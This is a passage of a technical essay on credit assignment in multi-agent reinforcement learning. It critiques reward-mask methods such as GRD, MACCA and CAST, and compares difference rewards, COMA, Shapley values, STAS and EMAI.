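GRD's rewards aren't always identifiable either. The steps of an episode depend on one another, so some differences between reward functions can cancel out over every possible episode. For example, robot 1 gets the low-battery fine back by the end of each shift, so every return is the same with or without the fine. But battery charge belongs in the mask only if the fine exists. The theorem in the GRD paper has no condition that rules out such cases.

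### CAST observes one sum

Zhang and colleagues claim a stronger result for CAST, even though the log doesn't contain the team rewards. They claim that if the mixing function $g$ is invertible and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, the masks are identifiable, and so are the individual rewards, up to an invertible transformation such as a logarithm. They had already made the identifiability claim in a 2024 workshop version.

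The AAMAS extended abstract sketches a two-step proof. The first step shows that the data determine the transformed rewards (the outputs of $g$), and the second uses nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) to recover the individual rewards from them.

ICA separates mixed signals. In the standard example, two microphones each record two people talking at once, and ICA recovers the separate voices by assuming that they are statistically independent. Nonlinear ICA allows more complicated mixing. CAST draws on *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). According to that paper, nonlinear ICA recovers independent hidden signals that an invertible function has turned into the observed data, if some further conditions hold.

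So nonlinear ICA needs the recordings from both microphones. With two agents and 100 time steps, CAST has 200 transformed rewards, but the log contains only their total, as if someone had added up all the readings from both microphones and recorded only the sum. If the transformed rewards are known, invertibility makes it possible to compute the individual rewards. But none of the theorem's assumptions makes it possible to recover the transformed rewards from their sum.

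The example with x₁ and x₂ is a counterexample here too, because CAST includes plain sums as a special case. Suppose agent 1's reward is x₁ minus the square of its action, and agent 2's is x₂ minus the square of its action. If we swap x₁ and x₂ but leave the action terms in place, every return stays the same, but both masks are wrong. The permitted transformations don't cover this error, since x₂ is not a transformed version of x₁. Unless the full proof adds an assumption, the masks aren't identifiable.

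Zhang and colleagues write that the additive assumption in earlier work "can yield identifiability" but may be too restrictive. The example shows that additivity isn't enough, and relaxing it leaves more possibilities open. In the earlier model of the medic and attacker, their individual rewards are $m$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the pair into $(m,\; b\,e^m)$. Another model could define the attacker's individual reward as $b\,e^m$ and use a $g that changes nothing. Without noise, both models give the same transformed rewards and return, but only the second has the medic's variables in the attacker's mask. The mask therefore depends on whether the model represents teamwork in $g$ or in the individual reward functions.

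Hidden signals can sometimes be recovered after information has been lost. *CaRiNG* (2024) describes a theory for time series in which hidden components can be recovered from some mixtures that aren't invertible. But this requires a theorem for the particular kind of lost information, and CAST's theorem relies on invertibility. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* warns that without suitable assumptions the hidden variables are not identifiable in general, so researchers can't make causal claims about the relations they recover between them.

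### Increasing transformations and risky choices

According to CAST's second theorem, an increasing transformation of the individual rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is meant to ensure that the remaining uncertainty about those rewards doesn't matter. The cubed-rewards example showed that the theorem can fail when rewards add up over several steps, and it can also fail within a single step when the outcome depends on chance.

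Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 4 or a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5. If the method recovers the square root of each reward, the sure option is worth 2 and the gamble is worth half of 3.16, or about 1.58. An agent trained on these estimates would choose the sure 4, even though taking square roots keeps the rewards in the same order.

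The theorem holds for a single step if each action's reward is certain. To preserve the order of all gambles, the transformation must multiply the reward by a positive number and may add a constant. CAST's first theorem allows a much wider range of transformations.

The recovered rewards may also have the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second theorem applies only if the recovered and true rewards are positively correlated, but this can't be checked from the log. If the estimate of the medic's reward has the wrong sign, a different $g$ can reverse it before the rewards are added, and the fit is equally good. A medic trained on this estimate would learn to minimize its true reward. Requiring $g$ to increase with every individual reward would prevent this, but the theorem requires only that $g$ be invertible.

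### What would make the split unique

The most direct remedy is to record some individual rewards. In the example with x₁ and x₂, suppose agent 1's reward is a weighted sum of the two variables. If its recorded reward is 3 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then the weights must be 1 and 0. Agent 2's reward is the team reward minus agent 1's. More complicated rewards would need more of these records, and a team of $N$ agents would need them for all but one agent.

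Some tasks supply individual rewards alongside the team reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study such tasks in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and warn that the individual rewards can be misleading or conflict with the team reward. Such rewards wouldn't help here, because they aren't parts of the recorded total.

Interventions alone can't show which of the competing splits is correct, because all of them predict the same team reward for every combination of states and actions, including combinations that an experimenter sets up. If a technician moves robot 1 and the team reward falls by two points, we learn that the robot's position matters to the team, but not whose individual reward fell. Moving one agent at a time does help if each agent's reward depends only on its own variables, because those variables then vary separately from the other agents'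 variables.

Without that restriction, an experimenter has to intervene on the rewards themselves to determine each agent's share. For example, the warehouse's owner could stop awarding points for robot 1's work for a day and leave robot 2's reward rule unchanged. The team reward logged that day would be robot 2's reward alone. Removing robot 1 from the warehouse instead could change robot 2's reward, which depends on where robot 1 is.

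A convention can also make a split unique, but without making it true. Statisticians use a technique called functional ANOVA to divide a function into a constant, a part for each variable and parts for their interactions. The division is unique if the variables are independent and every part must average to zero over each of its variables. Suppose the team reward is x₁x₂, and each variable is independently 0 or 1 with equal chances. The division is then

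$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

The last term depends on both variables, and the technique does not assign it to any agent. The other terms depend on how the log was collected. If each variable were 1 in nine out of ten logged cases, the two coefficients of ½ would become 0.9, even though the rule for the team reward would be the same.

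## Does a low mask value mean that a variable does not matter?

If the log recorded each agent's own reward, the team reward wouldn't have to be split, and a mask trained on an agent's reward couldn't credit the wrong agent. The mask could still give a low value to a variable that affects the reward, and a reader of the heatmap would wrongly conclude that the variable doesn't matter.

### Columns that repeat each other

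The joint state in Cooperative Navigation has 54 entries, of which 12 are messages that are always zero. The other 42 describe only 18 independent quantities: two velocity components and two position coordinates for each of the three agents, and two coordinates for each of the three landmarks. The rest is repetition, because Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, a later version of the task's code, calculates every offset by subtracting one position from another.

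So we can compute some entries from others. Suppose that, along the horizontal axis, agent 1 is at 0.2, agent 2 at 0.5 and landmark 1 at 0.9. Agent 1's offset to the landmark is 0.7 and its offset to agent 2 is 0.3. The difference, 0.4, is agent 2's offset to the landmark, so a mask can drop that entry without losing information.

Such a mask can hide the dependence that a multi-agent heatmap is supposed to show. Under OpenAI's rule, agent 1's reward depends on all 18 landmark offsets, six from each agent. But agent 1's own six landmark offsets and its four offsets to the other agents contain the same information. If we ignore movement during the time step, a model can predict agent 1's reward perfectly from these ten entries alone, and the sparsity penalty is lower for a mask with ten entries on than for one with 18. In the heatmap, all the columns for agents 2 and 3 would be blank, although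 moving agent 2 can change agent 1's reward.

In larger tasks, the state repeats more information. The state in Farama Foundation's *Simple World Comm*, a chasing game with six agents, has 192 entries, but only 38 quantities determine all of them: the agents' positions and velocities, the positions of five landmarks and one message of four numbers.

It isn't clear which entries the correct mask should have. The simulator calculates both the offsets and the rewards from positions, so strictly speaking the landmarks' positions are causes of the reward and the offsets are not. But the landmarks' positions have no columns of their own. We can rewrite the reward rule using several different sets of columns, and each gives a different mask.

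### Why repeated columns break faithfulness

The theorems behind GRD, MACCA and CAST all assume faithfulness, which repeated columns violate. If we can compute a parent of the reward from other columns, that parent is independent of the reward given those columns, even though it has an arrow into the reward.

A common defence of faithfulness is that a violation requires an exact coincidence, but this doesn't apply to an offset in a simulator, which is deterministic by design. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) cites a result that supports the defence for networks of yes-or-no variables. The probabilities that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so someone who picked the probabilities at random would practically never violate it. The paper also notes that deterministic variables, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, often cause violations in practice.

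Methods that test for independence can miss every cause of a reward. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is an exact function of X. In the warehouse, X could be robot 1's position, Y its distance from the station and Z its reward. Given the position, the distance adds no information about the reward, so the PC algorithm removes the link from distance to reward. Given the distance, the position adds no information either, so the algorithm also removes the link from position to reward, which leaves the reward with no causes.

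GRD and MACCA fail less badly because they don't run such tests. They are trained to predict the reward, so they need to keep at least one of the two columns. But the fit doesn't determine which one they keep, and that can depend on the penalty and the starting values. A low entry for distance would then mean only that the model can predict the reward without distance, using the variables whose entries are still on.

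Li, Dai and colleagues report in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that methods that score whole graphs can handle deterministic relations if they use exact search, which is guaranteed to find the graph with the best score. GRD, MACCA and CAST don't use exact search. GRD and MACCA use gradient descent, which can settle on a worse graph.

Another remedy is to change the columns. In 1996, Scheines and colleagues proposed removing the deterministic variables, according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021). For Cooperative Navigation, this would mean replacing the 54 columns with the 18 independent quantities. Researchers could also use one mask entry for each position or velocity instead of one per coordinate, leaving nine entries: three velocities, three agent positions and three landmark positions. *Causal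 discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) supports grouping in general, since faithfulness can hold between groups even when it fails among the components within them. A blank cell for agent 2's position would then be much better evidence that the position doesn't matter.

### Variables that matter only together

Faithfulness can also fail without repetition. Suppose a robot earns 1 point if exactly one of two doors is open, and each door is open half the time, independently of the other. If we know the state of only one door, the chance of earning the point is still one half, so we need both to predict the reward. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists such "xor-type" links among the ways faithfulness fails, along with cancelling paths and deterministic relations.

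Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) gives a noisy version in which every outcome has a positive probability, and a method that tests one variable at a time still deletes both true links.

A milder form of this problem can occur in GRD because it draws its masks at random. If the mask includes neither door or only one, the best prediction is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.25. If it includes both, the best prediction has no error. An arrow for one door is therefore useful only in draws that include the other. If both arrows have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws include both. If the penalty pushes both probabilities down to 0.1 before the reward network has learned the rule, only one draw in a hundred does. Training then provides very little evidence that either door matters, and the penalty may remove both arrows.

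### Small entries with large weights

MACCA's mask entries can take values between 0 and 1, so a low entry is ambiguous even when there is only one variable. Suppose the reward is 2x. The model can multiply x by a mask entry of 1 and then by a weight of 2 in the reward model, or by an entry of 0.01 and then a weight of 200. Both give the same prediction, but the L1 penalty on the smaller entry is a hundredth as large.

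The loss keeps falling as the entry shrinks and the weight grows to compensate, for example to an entry of 0.001 and a weight of 2,000. It therefore has no minimum at which the entry is informative about x. In practice, training ends after finitely many steps, so the weights may never get that large. A penalty on the reward model's weights would also limit the effect, but the MACCA preprint lists none among its hyperparameters.

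Thresholding makes the problem worse because it can remove a variable that the prediction depends on. The model with a mask entry of 0.01 predicts perfectly during training, but MACCA's threshold of 0.1 then sets that entry to 0, and the prediction changes from 2x to a constant. Even before thresholding, the heatmap cell for x is almost blank, although x determines the whole reward.

A large weight can undo a small mask entry but not an entry of exactly zero, so binary masks avoid this problem. In GRD, each draw either includes or omits an arrow if the samples are rounded. The smooth version of Gumbel-softmax allows entries between 0 and 1, but they vary randomly from draw to draw, so a fixed weight cannot suit all of them. For example, a weight of 200 would suit an entry of 0.01 but be far too large for one of 0.5. CAST defines its masks as binary, so they should also avoid the problem if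 training keeps them binary.

### Changing the units can change the mask

Wang and colleagues justify their threshold by citing earlier methods, including NOTEARS (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, *DAGs with NO TEARS*, 2018). NOTEARS learns a causal graph by gradient descent. In its basic form, it models each variable as a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. It fits the weights with an L1 penalty and a constraint that rules out cycles, then deletes every link whose weight is below a threshold.

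The comparison with NOTEARS is weaker than it looks. A NOTEARS weight is the whole effect of one variable on another, so a small weight means a small effect per unit change. Wang and colleagues apply their threshold to only one factor of a product, and the reward model can learn an arbitrarily large value for the other factor.

Even in NOTEARS, where a weight is an effect per unit, its size depends on the unit of measurement. If a robot loses 1 point per metre, the weight is −1 when the log records distance in metres and −0.01 when it records centimetres. A threshold of 0.1 on the size of the weight would delete the link only in the centimetre log.

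Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* how much such scales can matter. In the simulated data often used as benchmarks, variables tend to vary more the later they come in the causal order. A simple baseline that sorts variables by variance and then runs regressions could therefore compete with NOTEARS and similar methods. Those methods did much worse when all variables were rescaled to the same variance. Kaiser and Sipos (2021) argue in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* that NOTEARS is unsuitable for finding causes because it depends on scale.

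Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) dispute part of this diagnosis in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*. They give counterexamples to the claim that the order of the variances explains the methods' performance, and argue that gradient descent's tendency to get stuck in poor solutions may be a bigger problem. But they also find that the choice of threshold and sparsity penalty strongly affects the final graph, which is a concern for MACCA.

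Most of this debate is about the direction of causal arrows, which is already settled for reward masks because an arrow can only run from the state or action to the reward. But the masks are still sensitive to the units of the variables, and when variables are redundant, this sensitivity can make the mask select the wrong one.

In the warehouse log where robot 1 always loses 5 percentage points of charge per metre, the reward rises by 1 point for each metre the robot advances, or equivalently by 0.2 points for each percentage point of charge it loses. If the weights in the reward model stay close to 1 in size, the model needs a mask entry of about 1 to use the position, but only about 0.2 to use the battery. The L1 penalty is lower for the battery only because the log records charge in percent. If the log recorded charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, the reward would change by 20 points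 per unit of charge, and the penalty would be lower for the position.

Rescaling every column to the same variance removes this arbitrary advantage, but it doesn't make the position the preferred variable, because in this log the two columns would then carry the same information and incur the same penalty. GRD's penalty doesn't directly favor variables with large units, since the penalty on an arrow doesn't depend on the scale of its variable. Units can still affect how quickly GRD's networks learn.

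### Masks that carry information

A dynamic mask can leave out a cause and still predict the reward perfectly, because the network that computes the mask takes every variable as input. Suppose the reward is x₁ when x₂ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The mask network can set the entry for x₁ to 1 when x₂ is positive and to 0 when it isn't. The reward model then only has to output the masked value of x₁. The entry for x₂ is 0 at every step, although changing x₂ can change the reward.

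The penalty encourages this. If x₂ is positive half the time, the leaky mask averages 0.5 entries switched on per step. A mask that also kept x₂ on at every step would average 1.5, so its penalty would be three times as large.

Much more information can leak when mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the log has a column x₁ that is always 1, such as a flag showing that the robot is powered on, and the reward is x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. The mask network can output the value of x₂ as the entry for x₁, and 0 as the entry for x₂. The masked value of x₁ is then 1 × x₂, which is exactly the reward. The heatmap would show the constant flag as a cause and leave the only real cause, x₂, blank.

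*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies the same failure in explanations of ordinary classifiers. In the methods it examines, a selector network chooses a few features of each input, and a predictor network classifies the input from those features alone. When the two networks train together, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. For example, it could identify each of ten handwritten digits by revealing a single blank pixel at a different location for each digit. The predictor would be highly accurate, but the pixel would explain nothing. The selector can also omit variables that only determine which other variables matter, just as the mask above omits x₂.

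They solve this by training the predictor separately on random subsets of the features, so it can't learn a code from the selector and has to predict from the values it receives. A version of MACCA could similarly train the reward model on random masks before learning the mask network, although with only a team reward it would still face the problem of splitting that reward among the agents.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding more precisely in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*. Roughly, an explanation encodes if the choice of features gives information about the answer that the values of those features don't. In the example with x₁ and x₂, we can't tell from x₁ = 3 whether the reward is 3 or 0, but we can tell from the mask leaving x₁ on. They also show that existing scores for explanations, including the one Jethani and colleagues proposed,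 don't always rank an explanation without encoding above one with it.

MACCA's design allows its masks to leak in this way, though nobody has shown that the trained masks do. Leakage is one possible explanation for MACCA's scores with almost blank state masks. The static masks of GRD and CAST don't have this problem, because they can't contain information about the current state.

### What a dynamic mask could mean

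Unlike a static mask, a dynamic mask can correctly show that a variable influences the reward in some states but not in others. Researchers call this context-specific independence, and the factory cell that Guestrin and colleagues describe is an example.

One precise definition is that a variable's entry is 1 in a given state if we could change the reward by changing that variable alone, with everything else held at its current value. For the reward that equals x₁ when x₂ is positive, this gives:

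| x₁ | x₂ | Reward | Context mask for (x₁, x₂) | Leaky mask | General graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the second row, changing x₁ has no effect because x₂ is negative, but making x₂ positive would raise the reward to 3. In the third row, changing x₂ has no effect because x₁ is 0. The general causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the reward in all three rows, because the reward rule is the same.

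A variable belongs in the general graph if its entry in the context mask is 1 in at least one possible state. An average over states can hide this, since a variable that matters in one state in a hundred would have an average of 0.01 and look irrelevant. This is a practical concern in Cooperative Navigation, where expert agents rarely collide. Even the maximum over logged states will miss a variable that matters only in states the log doesn't contain.

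The definition also has to specify which changes count. Suppose two agents have the same vertical position but are far apart horizontally. A small change in their horizontal offset can't cause a collision, but changing it to 0 would. The entry is therefore 0 if only small changes count and 1 if any change does. Wang and colleagues don't define MACCA's entries in either way, and their loss doesn't enforce either definition.

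Multiplying the inputs by a correct context mask can also give the wrong reward prediction. Suppose a robot team earns 1 point if at least one of its two robots is at the station, and the log has a 1 for each robot that is there. When both are there, removing either one doesn't change the reward, so both context entries are 0. But multiplying both columns by 0 gives the same input as when neither robot is there, so the predicted reward is 0 instead of 1. Each entry is correct for its own variable, but the two variables still matter together.

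### When zero is a real value

The last example depends on the fact that multiplying a variable by 0 replaces its value with 0 rather than removing it from the input. 0 is often a meaningful value. In Cooperative Navigation, an agent whose offset to a landmark is (0, 0) is standing on that landmark. In the warehouse, a load of 0 means that the robot has no crate.

Setting masked inputs to 0 is mostly harmless when the mask is static and in its final form. If the entry for load is 0, the reward model receives a 0 at every step and can learn to ignore it. Before the mask reaches its final form, GRD draws its entries at random, so an input of 0 can be either a real zero or a masked value. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a landmark, and a robot is equally often at distances of 0.8 and 0. With an arrow probability of 0.5, an input of 0 comes from a real zero two thirds of the time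 and from a masked 0.8 the other third. The best prediction for that input is about −0.27, although the correct reward for a robot on the landmark is 0. The problem disappears as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

With a dynamic mask, the heatmap depends on which state of a variable is encoded as 0. When a variable is 0, multiplying it by 1 or by 0 gives the same prediction, so the penalty favours a mask value of 0. Suppose a robot earns 3 points when it holds a crate, and the log records its load as 1 when it holds one and 0 when it doesn't. The mask that fits the rewards with the lowest penalty sets the load's entry to 1 when the robot holds a crate and to 0 when it doesn't. The heatmap for an empty-handed robot would then make the load look irrelevant, although handing the robot a crate would immediately earn it 3 points. If the log used 1 for "empty" and 0 for "loaded", the pattern would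 be reversed.

The same thing could happen when an agent reaches its landmark. Both of its offsets are then 0, so the mask entries for them don't affect the prediction, and the penalty pushes those entries down. The agent's distance from the landmark could look irrelevant even though moving the agent away would lower the reward.

In some versions of these tasks, a relative position of zero can already mean either that something is hidden or that it is in exactly the same place as the observer. Farama Foundation notes that when an agent hides in a forest in *Simple World Comm*, the others see its relative position as (0, 0). A version of the simulators called *multiagent particle envs* similarly replaces everything outside an agent's field of view with zeros, including in Cooperative Navigation. With a mask, a zero can also mean that the mask removed the value.

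The reward model could distinguish these cases if it received the mask as an extra input. But if the mask is dynamic, this would give the mask network another way to leak information. Replacing a masked value with one drawn at random from other rows of the log would avoid giving 0 a special meaning, but would add noise to training.

### Causes that are missing from the log

So far, we have assumed that the log contains everything that affects the reward. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable, because we can't always observe every variable in the real world. Zhang and colleagues name hidden common causes and partial observation among the limits of GRD.

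A hidden cause can make an important variable look irrelevant. Suppose the warehouse pays a bonus of 1 point for moving a light crate and 4 points for a heavy one, but the log doesn't record weight. Robot 1 uses a motor power of 1 for light crates and 2 for heavy ones, and its penalty is the square of the power. The logged reward is therefore 0 at both power levels, and a sparse mask would leave motor power out. But if a technician raised the power to 2 while the robot carried a light crate, the reward would fall from 0 to -3.

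A learned mask can also make an irrelevant variable look important. If a damp floor fogs the robot's camera and also lowers its cleaning reward by a point, image contrast will help to predict the reward. Wiping the lens would change the contrast but not the reward.

The problems in these examples affect every mask method, static or dynamic, that learns from passive recordings. They matter less in the standard version of Cooperative Navigation, where the agents' combined observations contain all the positions and velocities. Zhang and colleagues use observations in place of the state in CAST's experiments, which is reasonable there but not when agents have a limited field of view. If no agent can see a landmark, all its offsets in the log are 0, but its distance from the nearest agent still affects the reward. Earlier observations could help because the landmark doesn't move, but CAST's individual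 reward function takes only the current step as input.

### High values can mislead too

A variable with a high mask entry may still not matter, because the reward model can give it a weight of 0. The variable may also be only a proxy for the real cause, like the battery in the warehouse, or a constant column through which a dynamic mask passes information about other variables.

Columns that duplicate other columns, or are calculated from them, can cause false links even in methods designed to find causal graphs. Tetrad's *PCD*, a manual page for a variant of the PC algorithm, gives sums, ratios and duplicates as examples of columns that can lead to spurious arrows, and the variant adds safeguards against them. Cooperative Navigation's offsets are another example because they are differences between positions.

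## Does a reward mask say how much credit an agent deserves?

Even an error-free mask would not settle how much credit an agent deserves, because people who ask this usually want to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Two agents and one landmark

Suppose two agents each stand 1 metre from a landmark. The team reward is minus the distance from the landmark to the nearer agent, so it is −1. If neither agent were there, the landmark would be uncovered and the team would lose 5 points.

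The reward depends on both positions, because either agent could raise it by stepping closer. If each agent's individual reward is half the team reward, both agents' masks have a 1 for both positions. There are at least three standard ways to measure how much credit each agent deserves here, and they give different amounts.

A difference reward compares the team reward with what it would have been without the agent. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) writes it as

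$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $z$ describes what all the agents do, $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$, and $G$ is the team reward. If we remove agent 1, agent 2 is still 1 metre from the landmark and the team reward is still −1. Agent 1's difference reward is therefore 0, and so is agent 2's. But removing both agents would cost the team 4 points, so difference rewards aren't shares of what the team achieved.

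Difference rewards were designed as a training signal. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces them to work by Wolpert and Tumer. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early version, which takes the team's reward in the actual state and subtracts its reward in a state where one agent is "clamped", or held fixed. Much of what the other agents contribute appears in both terms and cancels, so the signal stays fairly clear even in a large team.

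COMA, the method of *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), compares an agent's action with what the agent usually does. It trains a network to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the total reward the team can expect after the joint action $a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$'s credit is then

$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid s)\, Q\left(s, (a^{-i}, b)\right)$$

The sum over every action $b$ available to agent $i$ is the baseline. Each action is weighted by its probability under the agent's policy $\pi^i$, and the other agents' actions $a^{-i}$ stay fixed.

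Suppose the landmark task lasts one step, so that $Q$ is just the team reward. Each agent either stays or steps 1 metre closer, with equal probability, and this time both stayed. With agent 2's action fixed, the team's reward is −1 if agent 1 stays and 0 if it steps closer. The baseline is the average of these two rewards, −0.5, so agent 1's credit is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. The credit is negative because staying was worse than agent 1's average choice.

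The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. It imagines that the agents join the team one at a time, and averages what an agent adds over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

Here $C$ runs over all groups of agents (coalitions) that exclude agent $i$, and $v(C)$ is the reward the group would get alone. If agent 1 joins first, it raises the reward by 4 points, from −5 to −1. If it joins second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, as is agent 2's, and the two values add up to the 4 points the team gained compared with leaving the landmark uncovered.

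Moving agent 2 back to 3 metres changes every measure of credit but not the static mask:

| Agents 1 and 2 | Both at 1 metre | Agent 2 at 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Mask entries for the two positions | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Difference rewards | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| COMA's credit for staying | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

Similarly, if the penalty for an uncovered landmark were 50 points instead of 5, each agent's Shapley value in the first column would rise from 2 to 24.5, but the mask would stay the same.

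The right number depends on its purpose. The difference reward of 0 suits deciding whether to send one agent elsewhere, the Shapley value suits dividing a bonus between the agents, and COMA's credit suits training them.

### Credit without individual rewards

All three calculations have an advantage over individual-reward masks because they use only the team reward and so avoid the problem of splitting it. For example, the four models that split x₁ + x₂ differently between two agents would all give the same difference rewards and Shapley values.

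Difference rewards depend on the team reward for situations that never happened. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that computing them requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset. For tasks with neither, they train a network to predict the team reward from the state and the joint action, then use it to estimate the reward for alternative actions. This is ordinary regression on recorded rewards, and is easier than learning COMA's $Q$, whose training targets keep changing. But the network's accuracy depends on its data. If every row of the log has an agent near the landmark, the network can't learn from the log that leaving the landmark uncovered lowers the reward by 5.

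The alternatives also need more reward evaluations as the number of agents grows. For a simple one-step task with K agents, *Look Back* (2026) counts 1 + K evaluations per episode for difference rewards and 1 + 20K for COMA, or 61 and 1,201 with 60 agents. An exact Shapley value for 60 agents would need the reward of every possible coalition. There are more than a billion billion coalitions, so in practice researchers sample a few.

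Computing credit also requires choosing what "without the agent" means. Many versions replace the agent's action with a default action instead of removing the agent. In the landmark example, each agent's credit is 0 if the default is to stay and −1 if the default is to step closer. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) selects the default automatically from the agent's past experience, which also works when there are too many possible actions to list. The credit still depends on which default is selected.

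### Influence that arrives later

In football, a midfielder's pass at step 10 may allow a striker to score at step 14. The reward at step 14 depends directly on the ball and the shot, and the pass influences it only through the states in between. A correct reward mask therefore has no arrow from the pass to the reward, although there would have been no goal without the pass.

MACCA's masks contain only arrows into the reward at the same step, so the heatmap can't show this route. Q-values include later rewards, but each MACCA agent learns from its own estimated rewards. If the reward model assigns the whole reward for the goal to the striker, which might be accurate for step 14, the midfielder's later rewards include nothing for the pass. The midfielder would then have less reason to pass than if it had learned from the team reward.

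GRD's masks between time steps partly solve this problem. If a model of the football game had them, a reader could trace the arrows back from the reward for the goal to the ball's position, then to its earlier velocity, and then to the midfielder's kick.

A chain shows that the pass could have influenced the goal, but not by how much. Over many steps, chains tend to connect almost everything to everything else. One false arrow, like those GRD learned for the Ant robot, can also create many false chains.

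In a team, the pass leads to a goal only because the striker reacts to it by shooting. GRD's masks leave out this reaction, because arrows from states to actions belong to the policy. To trace the pass to the goal, we would also need to know how each teammate responds to what it sees.

### How timing affects the action entries

Whether an action has a direct arrow into the reward can depend on how the log is organised, even when the rules of the game are the same. OpenAI's particle simulators move the agents before computing the reward. If the log pairs the reward with the positions from before the move, an action's mask entry should be 1 whenever the move can change the agent's reward. If the log instead paired the reward with the positions after the move, the entry should be 0, because those positions would already determine the distances used to compute the reward.

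Even when there is a direct arrow from an action to the reward, it covers only a small part of the action's effect. Suppose an agent loses a point for every metre between it and a landmark. In the first of ten steps, it moves 0.1 metres closer than it otherwise would have, and its later moves stay the same. It is then 0.1 metres closer each time the simulator computes the reward, so it gains 1 point in total. The direct arrow accounts for 0.1 of that point, and the other 0.9 comes through the agent's later positions.

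### Learning contributions from totals

Several methods try to estimate contributions directly. *STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) aims to estimate Shapley values in tasks where the only recorded reward is one number at the end of the episode. Its network first finds related moments in the episode, then estimates what each agent adds at each step, hiding randomly chosen teammates to imitate smaller coalitions. Training adjusts the estimates until their sum matches the recorded reward.

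One task used to test STAS depends entirely on delayed influence. Alice and Bob start in locked rooms. Alice's key opens Bob's door, Bob can then fetch the key to Alice's door, and together they can reach a treasure worth 200 points. After 30,000 episodes, agents trained with STAS reached the treasure about 90 percent of the time, while agents trained with COMA never did. STAS evidently gives agents a useful training signal in this task.

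A more direct test of the credit used a chasing game with three predators. Over 1,000 episodes, the correlation between a predator's credit and its closeness to the prey (one divided by the distance) was 0.36 for STAS, 0.27 for an earlier method based on Shapley values, and about zero for COMA. Even for STAS, closeness accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in credit. Closeness is also a rough measure of contribution, since a predator that cuts off the prey's escape may be far away.

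A true Shapley value also depends on what each smaller coalition would earn, but the log only records rewards for full teams. The STAS network outputs each agent's added value directly, and training constrains only the total, so STAS has the same problem as the masks when dividing that total among agents.

### Interfering with the agents

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, a method that measures how important each agent is in a team that has already finished training. For each agent, EMAI trains a second policy that decides at every step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. This second policy is trained to keep the team's reward close to its normal level, and it earns a bonus for each replacement. EMAI counts an agent as important if the second policy rarely replaces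 that agent's actions. The method requires running the team many times, in a simulator or in the real task.

To test the rankings, the researchers randomised the top-ranked agent's action at each step and measured how much the team's reward changed. They divided this by the change when they randomised the action of an agent picked at random. Across seven tasks, EMAI's ratio was 11 to 118 percent higher than those of three other explanation methods. In Cooperative Navigation, adding noise to the top-ranked agent's observations lowered the reward by 23.6 points, compared with 17.5 to 18.1 points for the agents that the other methods ranked top. These tests intervene on agents as they run, so they are much better evidence about contribution than a correlation with distance.

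Learned masks can still miss agents that can substitute for each other. Suppose random moves would carry either of two agents away from the landmark. Randomising one wouldn't lower the reward as long as the other stayed, but randomising both would lower it a lot. EMAI's training would favour randomising exactly one, so it could rate one agent as important and its identical partner as unimportant. A test that randomises a single agent wouldn't expose the mistake.

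In EMAI's user study, 36 participants watched replays in which different methods had marked the critical agents. Seventy-five percent considered EMAI's explanations closer to human intuition, and 58 percent found them helpful for spotting flaws in the team's strategy. This is modest evidence that people like the explanations. The paper doesn't report whether participants could predict what the team would do without a marked agent, which would be a better test of understanding. Participants also saw marks on agents, not a grid of variables, so the study doesn't show whether people can use a mask heatmap.

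### Simulating the alternatives with a learned model

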